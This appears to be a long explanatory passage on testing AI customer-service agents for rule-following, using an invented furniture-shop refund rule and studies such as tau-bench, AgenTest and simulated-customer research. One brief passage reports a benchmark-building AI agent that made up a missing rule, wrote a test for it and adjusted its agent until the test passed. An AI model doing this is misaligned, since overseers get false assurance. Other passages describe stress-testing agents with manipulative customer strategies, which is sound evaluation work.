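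¬C = ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄

C₄ fails if the customer has no insurance or has insurance that does not cover the reason, so the rule splits into six cases. A dash means the fact makes no difference.

| Booked within 24 hours | Airline cancelled | Business class | Insured | Reason covered | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | – | – | May cancel |
| – | Yes | – | – | – | May cancel |
| – | – | Yes | – | – | May cancel |
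| – | – | – | Yes | Yes | May cancel |
| No | No | No | No | – | Must not cancel |
| No | No | No | Yes | No | Must not cancel |

When any one of several conditions is enough to allow an action, negating them one at a time would produce false rules. A tester who wrote "if the ticket is not business class, the agent must not cancel" would wrongly fail the agent that cancelled Mia Li's basic economy ticket, which could be cancelled because she had booked it only 21 hours earlier.

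AgenTest writes each case in *Given-When-Then* form, which comes from behaviour-driven development, a way of making software in which programmers and business staff first agree on examples of what the program should do. *Given* states the conditions that hold, *When* states the customer's request or another event, and *Then* states what the agent must do, must not do or may do. The first row of the table becomes "given that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, when the customer asks to cancel, then the agent may cancel." *When* never includes the agent's response, since that is what the test checks.

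AgenTest mined 483 rules for the three agents. Merging duplicates removed 120, the check for rules that apply more widely added 25, and the filter removed 19, which left 369. Splitting these by case gave 551 rules in Given-When-Then form. The researchers checked all 551 by hand and judged 88.0 per cent correct. Every rule from the tool definitions was correct, as were 91.2 per cent of those from the prompts and 80.6 per cent of those from general knowledge. By these percentages, about 43 of the 66 wrong rules came from general knowledge.

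Thirty of the 66, including a rule that the agent should refuse post-office-box addresses, had no support in their source. Nineteen contradicted the prompt or the tool descriptions. One of these prohibited duplicate items in an exchange, which the exchange function explicitly allows. The remaining 17 dropped a condition, for example by letting the agent compensate a gold member who had not complained about a delayed or cancelled flight. A tester who used the list unchecked would blame agents for breaking rules the business never had and would pass some actions the business forbids. The 88.0 per cent also does not account for requirements that AgenTest failed to find. Because the agent did not serve a real airline, nobody could confirm that the business wanted the rules inferred from general knowledge.

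### The shop's rule as Given-When-Then

The furniture shop's agent may refund a damaged item only if the customer declines a replacement part or none is in stock. Negating the whole condition gives the forbidden case, in which a part is in stock and the customer has not declined it.

| Given | When | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A matching part is in stock and the customer has not declined it | The customer reports the item damaged | The agent must offer the part and must not refund |
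| A matching part is in stock and the customer has declined it | The customer wants a refund | The agent may refund |
| No matching part is in stock | The customer reports the item damaged and wants a refund | The agent may refund |

The first two rows differ only in whether the customer has declined the part, but the original wording doesn't define declining. Suppose a customer opens with "My table came with a split leg and I want my money back." Her request for a refund could be read as declining a replacement leg, or as not declining anything, since nobody has offered her a leg and she may not know the shop has spares.

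How the rule is read can change the whole result. Suppose that in 200 conversations about damage, all with a part in stock, 60 customers open by demanding their money back. The agent refunds those 60 at once and offers everyone else a part. It broke the rule in 30 per cent of conversations if it had to offer a part before any refund, but in none if it was allowed to refund customers who demanded it.

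Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, suggests four questions to put to each clause of a policy before running any tests. They turn up more problems in the shop's rule:

- Does the clause cover this situation? A table that arrives with a leg missing may or may not count as damaged.
- Does it settle the edge cases? The warehouse may have no legs today but expect some on Thursday.
- Does it fit together with the other clauses? If the shop also takes back any item within 14 days (an invented rule), a customer could return the damaged table that way without hearing about the part.
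- Does it rest on an unstated assumption? "Declines" seems to assume that the agent has already made an offer.

Cao used these questions to find 17 gaps in the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench from the text alone. Some of the gaps had made agents look worse than they were. For example, the airline's agent can offer a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Agents consistently read this to mean that a customer who kept the reservation should get nothing. But the answer key included the certificate for these customers, and three models together passed only one of 24 attempts at the two tasks that depended on this clause. A tester might have mistaken these failures for a bad habit of withholding compensation.

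### Who decides what the rule means

The person responsible for the shop's money and its treatment of customers, here the owner, should settle such a question, not the tester or whoever writes the prompt. Staff can tell her what customers usually mean when they demand their money back, and a lawyer can tell her what the law requires. In the UK, the "may refund" in the second row might have to become "must refund" for the first 30 days, because a rule that only permits a refund also lets the agent refuse one.

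A vote is a poor way to settle what an ambiguous rule means. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy, such as what counts as "unused". Four models reached different decisions on identical cases, although decisions varied less within each model than between models. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. Borkakoty and colleagues note that human organisations handle such cases through discretion, escalation to senior staff and precedent. An agent may have none of these unless the business provides them.

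The decision should go into the policy document, where it applies to every conversation. Cao reports that Sierra fixed τ³-Bench tasks with ambiguous rules by changing the customer's instructions or the answer key, without changing the policy. Two of the tasks depended on whether a passenger with a basic economy ticket could upgrade it and then change the flights. After the fixes, the correct answer was yes in one task and no in the other, whereas one extra sentence in the policy would have settled both.

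Suppose the furniture shop's owner decides that a customer declines a part only if she turns it down after the agent has said one is available. Demanding her money back does not count as declining. Once the owner adds this to the policy document, the first row of the table covers a customer who starts by asking for her money back.

A language model could have answered the question in seconds, but its answer might have reflected the same habit the test was meant to find. A model inclined to refund could well propose that a customer who reports damage may choose between a part and a refund. AgenTest's filter would probably accept this rule, because the shop's data contain both parts and refunds and the filter does not check whether the owner wants the rule. The tester would then mark the immediate refund as correct. Quan and colleagues used one model to write the rules and another to run the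 agent, which offers only partial protection because different models learn from much of the same text. They did not measure whether the inferred rules leaned towards the agents' own habits.

Inferred rules are still useful as questions to ask the owner. An airline could easily say whether Alice may add a bag to Bob's reservation. Skipping the question is risky. One of the builders in *ττ-Bench* could not find a slide deck that the client's records cited, so instead of asking, it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted its agent until the test passed.

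## Choosing scenarios in which habit and rule lead to different actions

The furniture shop's rule is now precise enough to check, but many conversations about damaged furniture would not show whether the agent follows it. For example, when the warehouse has no legs in stock, the agent would pass by habit even without the rule. The tester therefore needs *discriminating scenarios*, in which the habit and the rule lead to different actions.

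### Passing without the rule

*GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's score depends on the rules it receives. The test has 1,272 tasks, mostly in Chinese, in which a model reads some business rules and a case, then gives or chooses an answer. GPT-4o got 86.48 per cent right with the rules and 80.90 per cent without them. It therefore got at least 67 per cent of the tasks right both times, and a correct answer on those tasks is no evidence that it used the rules.

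The gap depended on the task. Without the rules, GPT-4o lost 13.8 points on summaries and 10.2 on deciding whether two product listings matched, but only about one point on judging whether a text was relevant. When choosing a reply in a customer conversation, it was right every time with the rules and 95.56 per cent of the time without them. A business that tested only these conversations would see a perfect score but learn very little about whether the model follows its rules.

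Other tasks were too hard to be informative. On shopping-coupon calculations, GPT-4o scored 13.46 per cent with the rules and 7.69 per cent without them. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 65.38 per cent, and its score rose to 86.54 per cent when Diao and colleagues rewrote the rules as equations, so many of its failures evidently came from the difficulty of turning the rules into a calculation. A good scenario for telling habit from rule is easy apart from the conflict between them. In the split table leg scenario, for example, the agent only has to look up the stock and offer the customer a leg.

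In the 2024 τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o did only slightly worse on the retail tasks without the policy document, but far worse on the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also removed the policy for the weaker GPT-3.5, whose score fell from 20.0 to 14.5 per cent on retail and from 10.8 to 9.6 per cent on airline. The airline's rules were no easier for GPT-3.5 to guess, but it could hardly apply them even with the document, so removing it made little difference. Both models are old, but a small drop can still mean either that the model guessed the rules or that it could not use them.

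Removing a whole policy document also removes facts the agent needs. The airline's policy gave the current time, which an agent needs to work out whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours. Some of GPT-4o's large drop may have come from missing facts like this. A tester who wants to study one rule should delete only that rule.

According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that immediately ends the conversation passes 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent of its retail tasks. In many of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database should end up unchanged in these tasks, so a check of its final state cannot distinguish an agent that properly refuses from one that does nothing.

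GPT-4o, given the policy, scored about 33 per cent on the airline tasks, less than an agent that did nothing. An agent that tends to grant requests will fail many of the tasks that an idle agent passes, which may also explain why GPT-4o did so badly without the policy. Requests that the agent should refuse therefore make good scenarios for telling habit from rule-following, provided that the test also checks what the agent told the customer.

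Such requests can be scarce in an existing test set. *PolicyGuide* (2026) sorted the 40 retail and 40 telecom tasks in one standard selection from τ²-Bench and found that the agent had to prevent a forbidden change in only four retail tasks, compared with 21 telecom tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 165 of 555 tasks check that the agent leaves something alone. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2 per cent of attempts at those tasks, and most of their failures came from leaving required work undone. An overall score mixes those failures with broken prohibitions, so the tester should count the two separately.

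### Running each scenario with the rule, without it and with it reversed

A tester can check whether a scenario distinguishes following the rule from following habit by running it on three versions of the agent. The first has the rule in its policy document, the second has the rule deleted, and the third has it reversed. The starting data, the tools and the description of the simulated user stay the same. For the furniture shop, the reversed rule is "For an item reported damaged, offer a refund first. Send a part only if the customer declines the refund."

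The tester keeps a scenario as discriminating if it meets two conditions:

- Reversing the rule changes what the agent ought to do.
- Without the rule, the agent usually does something that the rule forbids.

Here are three versions of the complaint about the table. The second column gives the expected behaviour of an agent that habitually refunds unhappy customers.

| Scenario | Agent without the rule | Correct under the rule | Correct under the reversed rule | Use |
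|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen legs in stock, customer wants her money back | Refunds | Offer a leg | Refund | Discriminating |
| No legs in stock, customer wants her money back | Refunds | Refund | Refund | Control |
| Fourteen legs in stock, customer asks for a new leg | Sends a leg | Offer a leg | Offer a refund | Not a test of the rule |

The scenario with no legs in stock is a useful control because habit and rule lead to the same action. Suppose the owner reacts to the first failures by adding "Never refund without approval" to the policy document. The agent might then do well whenever a leg is in stock but refuse refunds when the shop has nothing else to offer, a failure the control would catch.

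The customer who asks for a new leg shows why both conditions are necessary. Reversing the rule changes the correct action, but under the original rule an agent passes by simply doing what she asks. The scenario would distinguish following the rule from following habit if the shop adopted the reversed rule, because the agent would then have to offer her a refund she had not asked for.

Neither condition depends on how the agent behaves with the original rule in place. Keeping only scenarios in which adding the rule changes the agent's behaviour would discard the failure the tester is looking for, because an agent with a very strong habit would refund the table with or without the rule. Keeping only the scenarios that the agent fails would make it look worse than it is, and the shop would have no tests that would show whether a later version had started to fail the others.

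In a hypothetical test, the tester runs the discriminating scenario 20 times on each version. The agent offers a leg first in one run without the rule, in 13 with the rule, and in none with the reversed rule. The rule clearly affects the agent, but in seven of the 20 runs with the rule, the agent still refunds at once. These refunds fit the habit, although the tester has not yet excluded other causes, such as a misread stock record.

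The reversed rule helps to show whether the agent's 13 passes came from following the rule. If the agent had still offered a leg in most runs when told to refund first, it could not have been following the rule in either version. It might have been offering parts whenever the policy document mentioned them, or been reluctant to pay out at all. Either habit would look like obedience under the original rule but become a problem when the owner changed her policy.

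Such changes are common in real businesses, and researchers have built tests around them. Diao and colleagues used language models to modify the rules of their tasks so that the correct answers changed. In one example, the task is to determine whether two products are identical, and a rule update can change the answer although the products stay the same. Choi and colleagues used mistakes in τ-bench's answer keys. Where a key contradicted the written policy, they treated the key as a new policy that the agent had to learn. After the original task, they gave the agent related ones to see whether it had adapted. The furniture shop could use its own old policies in the same way.

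The three versions must differ only in the rule. If the description of the refund function also includes "use only after the customer has declined a part", deleting the rule from the policy document leaves a second copy in place, and reversing it there gives the agent contradictory instructions. The tester should also repeat the run without the rule whenever the shop changes models. If the new model offers parts without the rule, the scenario can no longer show whether that model is following the rule or its own habit, but it still belongs in the regression suite.

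### Varying how the request arrives

An agent that offers a replacement leg in response to a simple complaint may still give a refund if the customer presents the same facts in a different order or adds a misleading remark. Quan and colleagues measured the effect of such variations by running AgenTest on the 551 rules it had mined.

AgenTest first turns the *Given* part of each rule into conditions on the database. At the furniture shop, "a matching part is in stock" would become the condition that the quantity in the parts table is greater than zero. AgenTest then searches for records that meet the conditions, and edits a record if it finds none. This worked for 504 of the 551 rules. Of the other 47, 26 were incorrect and 21 needed a situation that the database could not represent.

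In the first round, the simulated customer was as cooperative as possible. It stated its request and the relevant facts at the start, answered questions, confirmed when asked and left when the agent finished or refused. In two further rounds, AgenTest gave it one of 67 *interaction strategies*, ways of presenting the same kind of request that make a violation more likely. Quan and colleagues wrote these strategies before testing, for different kinds of rules. For a rule that sets a limit, for example, the customer doesn't mention the item that exceeds the limit until asked.

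Five of the ideas behind these strategies adapt easily to the split-leg scenario. In every version below, the warehouse has 14 legs in stock, and the customer's temper should stay the same so that the tester changes only one thing at a time.

| Variation | What the customer does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late information | Asks to send the table back, and mentions the split leg only when asked why | Offer a leg once it knows about the damage |
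| Near miss | Grumbles about having to fit the leg herself, but does not turn it down | Ask whether she wants the leg, and not refund yet |
| False premise | Says she knows the shop keeps no spare legs for this table | Check the stock and offer a leg |
| Early consent | Agrees in advance to "whatever gets my money back" | Offer a leg |
| Reasonable need | Says she needs the money today to buy another table before Saturday | Offer a leg |

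A variation can accidentally change the correct action. If the customer says she turned down a leg by phone yesterday, the owner might count that as declining the part. The tester should ask the owner before using the scenario. AgenTest fixes the expected behaviour before each run. It also excludes a case if a correct sequence of tool calls does not work in a fresh copy of the data, because the case might be impossible for any agent to pass.

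The strategies made a large difference. These are the results for the agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Simulated customer | Runs | Rules broken | Runs that exposed a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain throughout | 504 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 1,512 | 84 | 6.9% |
| Strategies chosen adaptively | 1,512 | 89 | 7.7% |

Comparing 6 broken rules with 89 exaggerates the effect because the plain customer had only a third as many runs. The rates per run still differ by a factor of about six. The 1,512 adaptive runs include the first round, which used no strategy. By these percentages, about 11 per cent of the runs that used a strategy exposed a violation.

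The adaptive version of AgenTest gave priority to strategies that had already exposed violations and lowered the priority of those that had repeatedly failed to. This uncovered only five more rules than choosing strategies at random, a difference that could be due to chance. A tester at the furniture shop could get most of the benefit from a short list of variations like the one above, without an elaborate way of choosing between them.

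These rates also don't predict how often the agents would break rules with real customers. AgenTest picked situations in which mistakes were likely, and real customers may rarely make requests in those ways. A violation under a strategy shows that the agent can break the rule. To estimate how often it does so in practice, the shop would need a test in which each kind of scenario appears about as often as it does with its customers.

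### Covering all the rules

AgenTest gives every rule its own scenario, so the tester can see which rule an agent violated and which rules have no test. Other approaches start from whole tasks and may never test some rules. Quan and colleagues compared AgenTest with three of these approaches on the same agents.

People wrote τ²-Bench's 278 tasks by hand. Human writers can invent awkward but plausible customers and make sure that only one outcome is correct. But this takes time, and the writers' choices may favour particular agents. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the original τ-bench may have this bias, because they refined its draft tasks using an agent that ran on GPT-4-turbo.

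Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, generate tasks by combining rules. A language model lists the rules in a policy, rates the difficulty of each one and scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two rules are to come up in the same conversation. The program picks a target difficulty and a first rule at random. It then moves from rule to rule, with a preference for pairs that have high scores, until the difficulties add up to the target. If E(g, h) is the score for rules g and h, the chance of moving from g to h is

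P(h | g) = E(g, h) / Σₖ E(g, k)

where the sum covers all the rules k that could follow g. Suppose that at the furniture shop the damage rule scores 8 with the rule on delivery dates and 2 with the rule on gift cards, and that there are no other rules (all invented). The program then moves from damage to delivery dates 80 per cent of the time. The language model finally writes a customer request that involves the chosen rules, along with matching records for the database.

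This produces varied conversations that involve several rules. All six models that Levi and Kadar tested did worse as the difficulty rose. But the pair scores are a language model's guesses about what customers ask for. A shop with a year of complaints on file could count how often two subjects come up together and use those figures instead.

Tasks written by a language model can also misstate what the agent should do. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, address this by having GPT-5.4 describe the rules twice. They give the model a policy passage, favouring those that earlier tasks have neglected, and it writes a customer request with specific facts. It then writes checks on the agent's tool calls, such as "must not call the refund function". Separately, it writes a *world model*, a formal description of what each tool requires and changes. A *solver*, a program that searches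 for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for disagreements between the checks and the world model.

Suppose the only check for the split leg is that the agent must look up the stock, while the world model permits a refund only if no part is in stock or the customer has declined one. The solver finds that an agent could look up the stock, see 14 legs in stock and refund the table anyway. This sequence passes the check but breaks the world model's refund rule, so the check is probably too weak, and the language model adds a check that forbids the refund. The solver also searches for sequences that the world model allows but a single check rejects. These could expose an unnecessary check, such as one requiring the agent to look up the customer's address.

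Anand and colleagues generated 703 tasks from six policies and kept 285. They inspected the tasks that the solver had approved and found none in which GPT-5.4 had made the same mistake in both descriptions, but they removed a few for other faults, such as a check that demanded one exact wording. When a policy is ambiguous, both descriptions may follow the same wrong reading, so their agreement cannot settle what the policy means. The solver searched only sequences of up to 16 tool calls, and the checks do not cover what the agent tells the customer. At the furniture shop, the checks could detect a forbidden refund but not whether the agent had offered a leg in its message.

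For each approach, Quan and colleagues counted how many of AgenTest's rules they caught the agents breaking. Figures separated by a slash are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, in that order.

| Approach | Source of the scenarios | Rules broken | Runs per broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | People write whole tasks | 5 / 8 | 55.6 / 34.8 |
| IntellAgent | A program samples combinations of rules | 20 / 41 | 51.0 / 24.9 |
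| MANTRA | A model writes tasks from parts of the policy and a solver checks them | 6 / 12 | 110.0 / 55.0 |
| AgenTest | Each rule gets its own scenario, then variations | 89 / 121 | 17.0 / 12.5 |

The three other approaches together exposed 26 broken rules on DeepSeek and 49 on Qwen. In 70 of the 93 DeepSeek conversations where IntellAgent found a confirmed violation, the agent had broken the same rule by stating information that came from neither the customer nor a tool.

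Parts of the comparison favour AgenTest. The researchers read all of its runs, but for the other approaches they read only the runs that each approach's own judge had marked as failures, so violations those judges missed did not count. IntellAgent could not run the telecom agent. MANTRA's tests had no simulated customer and included an instruction to the agent not to ask for confirmation, which ruled out one common kind of violation. Still, on the airline and retail agents alone, with equal numbers of conversations, AgenTest exposed 64 broken rules on DeepSeek, compared with IntellAgent's 20, and 89 on Qwen, compared with 41.

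The other approaches found violations of 20 rules on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that AgenTest had tested without finding any. Most came up in long conversations in which the customer had several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation. Yao and colleagues noticed in 2024 that agents did worse on retail tasks that required more changes to the database, and sometimes forgot requests from early in the conversation.

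The furniture shop therefore also needs some scenarios with several goals. The customer might change the delivery address for a lamp, ask when her sofa will arrive and only then mention that her table has a split leg. If the agent refunds the table here but offers a replacement leg when damage is the only subject, the tester can remove one goal at a time to see which of them affects the decision. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten rules make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. It makes sense to test each rule alone first, then sample combinations that often come up in the same conversation.

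### Checking a test set by damaging it

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) planted flaws in sets of scenarios to find out whether a language model can tell a good set from a bad one, much as programmers plant bugs in working code to see whether their tests catch them. They used IntellAgent to generate 975 airline and retail tasks, and had language models rate how well the expected behaviour in each task fitted the customer's request and the policy. The models also identified the rules that each customer's request went against.

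The researchers then swapped the expected behaviours in 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the tasks, so that a customer who wanted to cancel a flight might be paired with the behaviour expected for one who wanted to add a bag. The rating for how well the expected behaviour fitted the request fell steadily as the share of swapped tasks rose. They also paired airline tasks with the retail policy and vice versa, and all three ratings that involved the policy fell substantially.

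This damage was easy to notice. A real mistake in an expected behaviour is more likely to be a missing condition or confirmation than a mix-up with a different request. A person who rated 50 of the undamaged tasks agreed only moderately with the language models on the subtler question of whether the expected behaviour fitted the policy or the request. Across all the ratings, the correlation (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking) ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, and was highest for the number of rules a request broke.

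The ratings helped find real mistakes. In one generated task, a customer wanted to cancel his flight, but the expected behaviour began with the agent changing the reservation and asking for a payment method, so an agent that simply cancelled the flight would have failed the task.

Koren and colleagues also measured how much of a policy a test set challenges. They counted a rule as covered if customers in at least three tasks asked for something it forbids. The 50 handwritten airline tasks in τ³-Bench covered 31 per cent of the policy's rules according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46 per cent according to GPT-5.4. With this threshold, a set with exactly one good scenario for each rule would score zero. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the rules conflict with an agent's habits, because an agent might refuse some of the forbidden requests without having read the policy.

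The furniture shop can plant more realistic errors in its own scenarios to test whoever reviews them, whether a colleague or a language model. The tester might take ten of the 50 (invented) scenarios and make one small error in the expected behaviour of each, such as permitting a refund while a leg is in stock and the customer has not declined it. The reviewer should find most of the ten. If the reviewer approves the early refunds, the set may already contain similar mistakes, and the agent could be passing some tests by breaking the rule.

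## Building the simulated user and checking it against real people

A scenario needs a simulated customer as well as the right expected behaviour. If the customer mentions that a spare leg would do, the agent can pass without following the rule. If she is easier to deal with than the shop's real customers, the agent will look better than it is. A careful description of the customer prevents most of these mistakes, but only a comparison with real people can show whether she is realistic.

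### Writing the description

The description has to settle what the customer knows, what she wants, what she reveals and when she leaves. This one is for the split leg scenario, and every detail in it is invented:

> You are Ruth Carver, and you are writing to a furniture shop's chat service. The dining table you ordered arrived this morning with one leg split along its length. You have not contacted the shop about it before. Six people are coming to dinner on Saturday, and you need a table by then. You assume you will have to get your money back and buy another one, so you open by asking for a refund. Your order number is 48213. Give it only when the agent asks. Mention the dinner only if the agent asks about timing or suggests something that will take several days. You do not know what the shop keeps in stock, and you never bring up spare parts yourself. If the agent offers a refund or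 a new leg that will arrive before Saturday, accept it. If the agent refuses to do anything, object once and then give up. You are fed up but not rude. Write one or two short sentences at a time. If the agent asks for something that is not in this description, say you don't know. Leave when the agent confirms that it has sent the leg or refunded the money, or when you have given up. Do not leave while the agent is waiting for your answer.

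The description leaves out what a real customer wouldn't know: the rule, the fourteen legs in the warehouse, the £9 each leg costs the owner, and the checks the tester will run on the trace. If the simulated user knew these things, she might ask "Couldn't you just send me a leg?", and the agent would then offer one because she had asked.

The instruction about accepting a leg carries a similar risk. The simulated user needs it to react consistently, but it also puts the idea of a spare leg into the model's prompt. The tester should search the traces for runs in which Ruth brought up the leg anyway. It is safer to leave the instruction out at the start and have the test program add it once the agent has offered a leg.

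Telling Ruth to say "I don't know" keeps the model from inventing facts. If she made up a story about the courier dropping the table, a different rule might apply, and the expected behaviour would no longer be correct.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) added two checks in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* to keep a simulated user to its description. For the first, they split the customer's goal into separate pieces of information, and a language model records after each message which pieces the agent has received. If the simulated user tries to leave before giving them all, the program makes it supply the rest. The second check uses another model call to stop the simulated user from leaving while the agent still has something to do or is waiting for a yes. Without this check, Ruth might leave when the agent asks "Shall I send the leg?", and the database would show no order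 for a leg even though the agent had followed the rule.

### Adding realistic behaviour

The interaction strategies in the previous section change how a request reaches the agent. Testers can also change what the customer is like. Shim and colleagues drew on marketing research and on records of real conversations with language models to add four kinds of difficult behaviour:

- The customer asks for something the agent's tools cannot do, such as a window seat when the booking function has no option for seats.
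- She wanders off the subject, and complains if the agent ignores her remarks.
- She may lose her temper when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information but hasn't finished. The chance rises each time, and once angry she stays cynical.
- She sends very short messages ("Book train, 2") or breaks off in the middle of one. The program treats the missing part as unsaid, so she has to repeat it.

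Shim and colleagues ran five models as agents on 89 booking tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks, four times each. In slides about the work, they report that GPT-4.1-mini held up fairly well with difficult customers but most of the other models did worse. Small models that they had trained on conversations with cooperative customers improved much less with difficult customers than with cooperative ones. A business that tunes its agent on polite simulated customers could therefore get an agent that works well mainly with polite customers.

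The setup still left out some real customer behavior. Real customers forget things, but the researchers regenerated any conversation in which the simulated customer had not conveyed her whole goal. They also dropped eight τ-bench tasks in which the agent should hand over to a human, because agents handed over too often when customers were difficult. The furniture shop would want to count those handovers, since each one takes staff time.

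A prompt that says "be impatient" gives little control over how impatient the simulated customer is. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TraitBasis, that instead adjusts the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. TraitBasis finds a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as impatience, incoherence or scepticism. Adding more or less of that direction strengthens or weakens the trait, and the method can combine several traits without further training. Agents did on average 4 to 20 per cent worse on a version of τ-bench with these customers. The method requires access to the activations, so a business cannot use it with a model available only through the developer's service.

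Some traits seem to matter more than others. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer support for online shops, ran GPT-4o as the agent on 20 tasks with eight combinations of customer temper, patience and clarity. GPT-4o succeeded 58.3 per cent of the time with calm, patient and clear customers. Anger alone reduced this only to 55.0 per cent, but impatience reduced it to 48.1 per cent and vagueness to 45.0 per cent. With customers who were angry, impatient and vague, it was 40.0 per cent. These were tasks that the customer's persona strongly affected, and 20 are too few to say much about the smaller differences.

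All these results concern success on whole tasks. An angry customer might hardly affect the agent's success rate and still get more refunds that break the rule. The furniture shop needs to test that directly, by simulating Ruth both calm and angry with everything else unchanged.

Simulated users may also lack the knowledge that a business's customers have. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave its simulated users a profile of the customers the business most wants, including their budget and their authority to make a purchase. It also gave them company material such as product catalogues and answers to common questions, since many customers read a company's website before they write to it. With both, the simulated users exposed an average of 38.6 distinct errors in a sales agent, compared with 29.0 without the customer profiles and 13.6 without the company material. For a shopping agent,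 the figures were 18.0, 14.4 and 13.0.

These errors included unhelpful, long-winded and false answers. A language model listed them, and about a quarter of the errors on its lists did not match those human experts had found. Two people also rated how human the sales agent's simulated users sounded. On a three-point scale, they gave the simulated users 2.58 with all the business information and 2.20 without the company material, and they gave real people 2.90.

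SAGE's company material can include stock tables and customer records. The furniture shop should give Ruth only what is on its public website, because she would learn about the fourteen legs from the stock table.

The shop's own records can also show which customers to simulate. Suppose that of 200 customers who complained about damage last year, 90 first asked for their money back, 70 asked for a new table and 40 only described the damage. The tester can write a description of each kind of customer and simulate them in those proportions. The records can also show how long customers' messages are and how many customers mention a deadline. Matching the records makes the mix of customers realistic, although each simulated customer may still behave unlike a real person.

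Ordinary customers, however difficult, do not test whether an agent can resist someone who deliberately sets out to manipulate it.

### How simulated users differ from real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in the original τ-bench, with three people doing each of its 165 tasks from written instructions. They then ran 31 language models as simulated users on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

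In one retail task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for his details, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The simulated user, which ran on GPT-4o, replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0 per cent of its messages, against 15.3 per cent for people. It also suggested a different approach more than twice as often (19.1 against 8.4 per cent), where a person was more likely to complain or repeat the request.

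To compare the models, Zhou and colleagues scored each of these measures as

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's figure and H is the human one. Equal figures score 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and only 7 for short messages. The researchers averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour, then combined them with measures of how closely the agent's success and the ratings of its work matched those from people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100 overall. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Models that were better in general were not reliably better at playing customers.

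The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users than with real people. Its success rate was 63.6 per cent with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. The rate was below 63.6 per cent with four models trained to imitate people or play roles, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to poor role-playing. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

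The gap between simulated users and a shop's actual customers could be larger. A language model removed conversations in which the participant had played the role carelessly, but a shop cannot screen out careless customers. The participants also had no money at stake and could see some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which customers normally cannot see.

A simulated user that is more cooperative than a real person can also cause failures that look like the agent's fault. In one airline task, the agent pointed out that the reservation number was for a different trip. The simulated user admitted that it wasn't sure of the number, but told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The real person in the same task kept answering "Wrong reservation". A tester who looked only at the database might have blamed the agent for adding bags that the simulated user had asked for.

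An obvious remedy is to tell the model to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with a new prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11 | 44 | 28 |
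| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved towards the human figures, but uncertainty overshot them and emotion went down. The overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work, but the tester has to measure whether a more detailed prompt gives a more realistic customer.

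Simulated users also make poor reviewers. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey that participants had completed, it rated the agent as much more human-like than they had and gave a higher rating for willingness to use it again. Real customers' opinions are also an unreliable guide to whether the agent followed the rules. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that passed. The customer who got £240 back for a split leg would have been satisfied. A judge that applies the rule itself has to decide whether the agent followed it.

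### Which customers the simulator represents badly

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They ran each task five times in simulation and used the results to sort the tasks into six difficulty levels, with three tasks in each. Each participant then did four tasks.

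An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose (with invented figures) that the furniture shop runs 60 easy and 40 hard scenarios. The agent succeeds in 90 per cent of the easy ones with simulated users and 80 per cent with people. In the hard ones, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time with simulated users and 45 per cent with people. Both averages are 66 per cent, although the simulator is wrong about both kinds of scenario. Seshadri and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the gap over the levels:

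gap = Σᵢ wᵢ × |human success at level i − simulated success at level i|

where wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the shop, this gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points.

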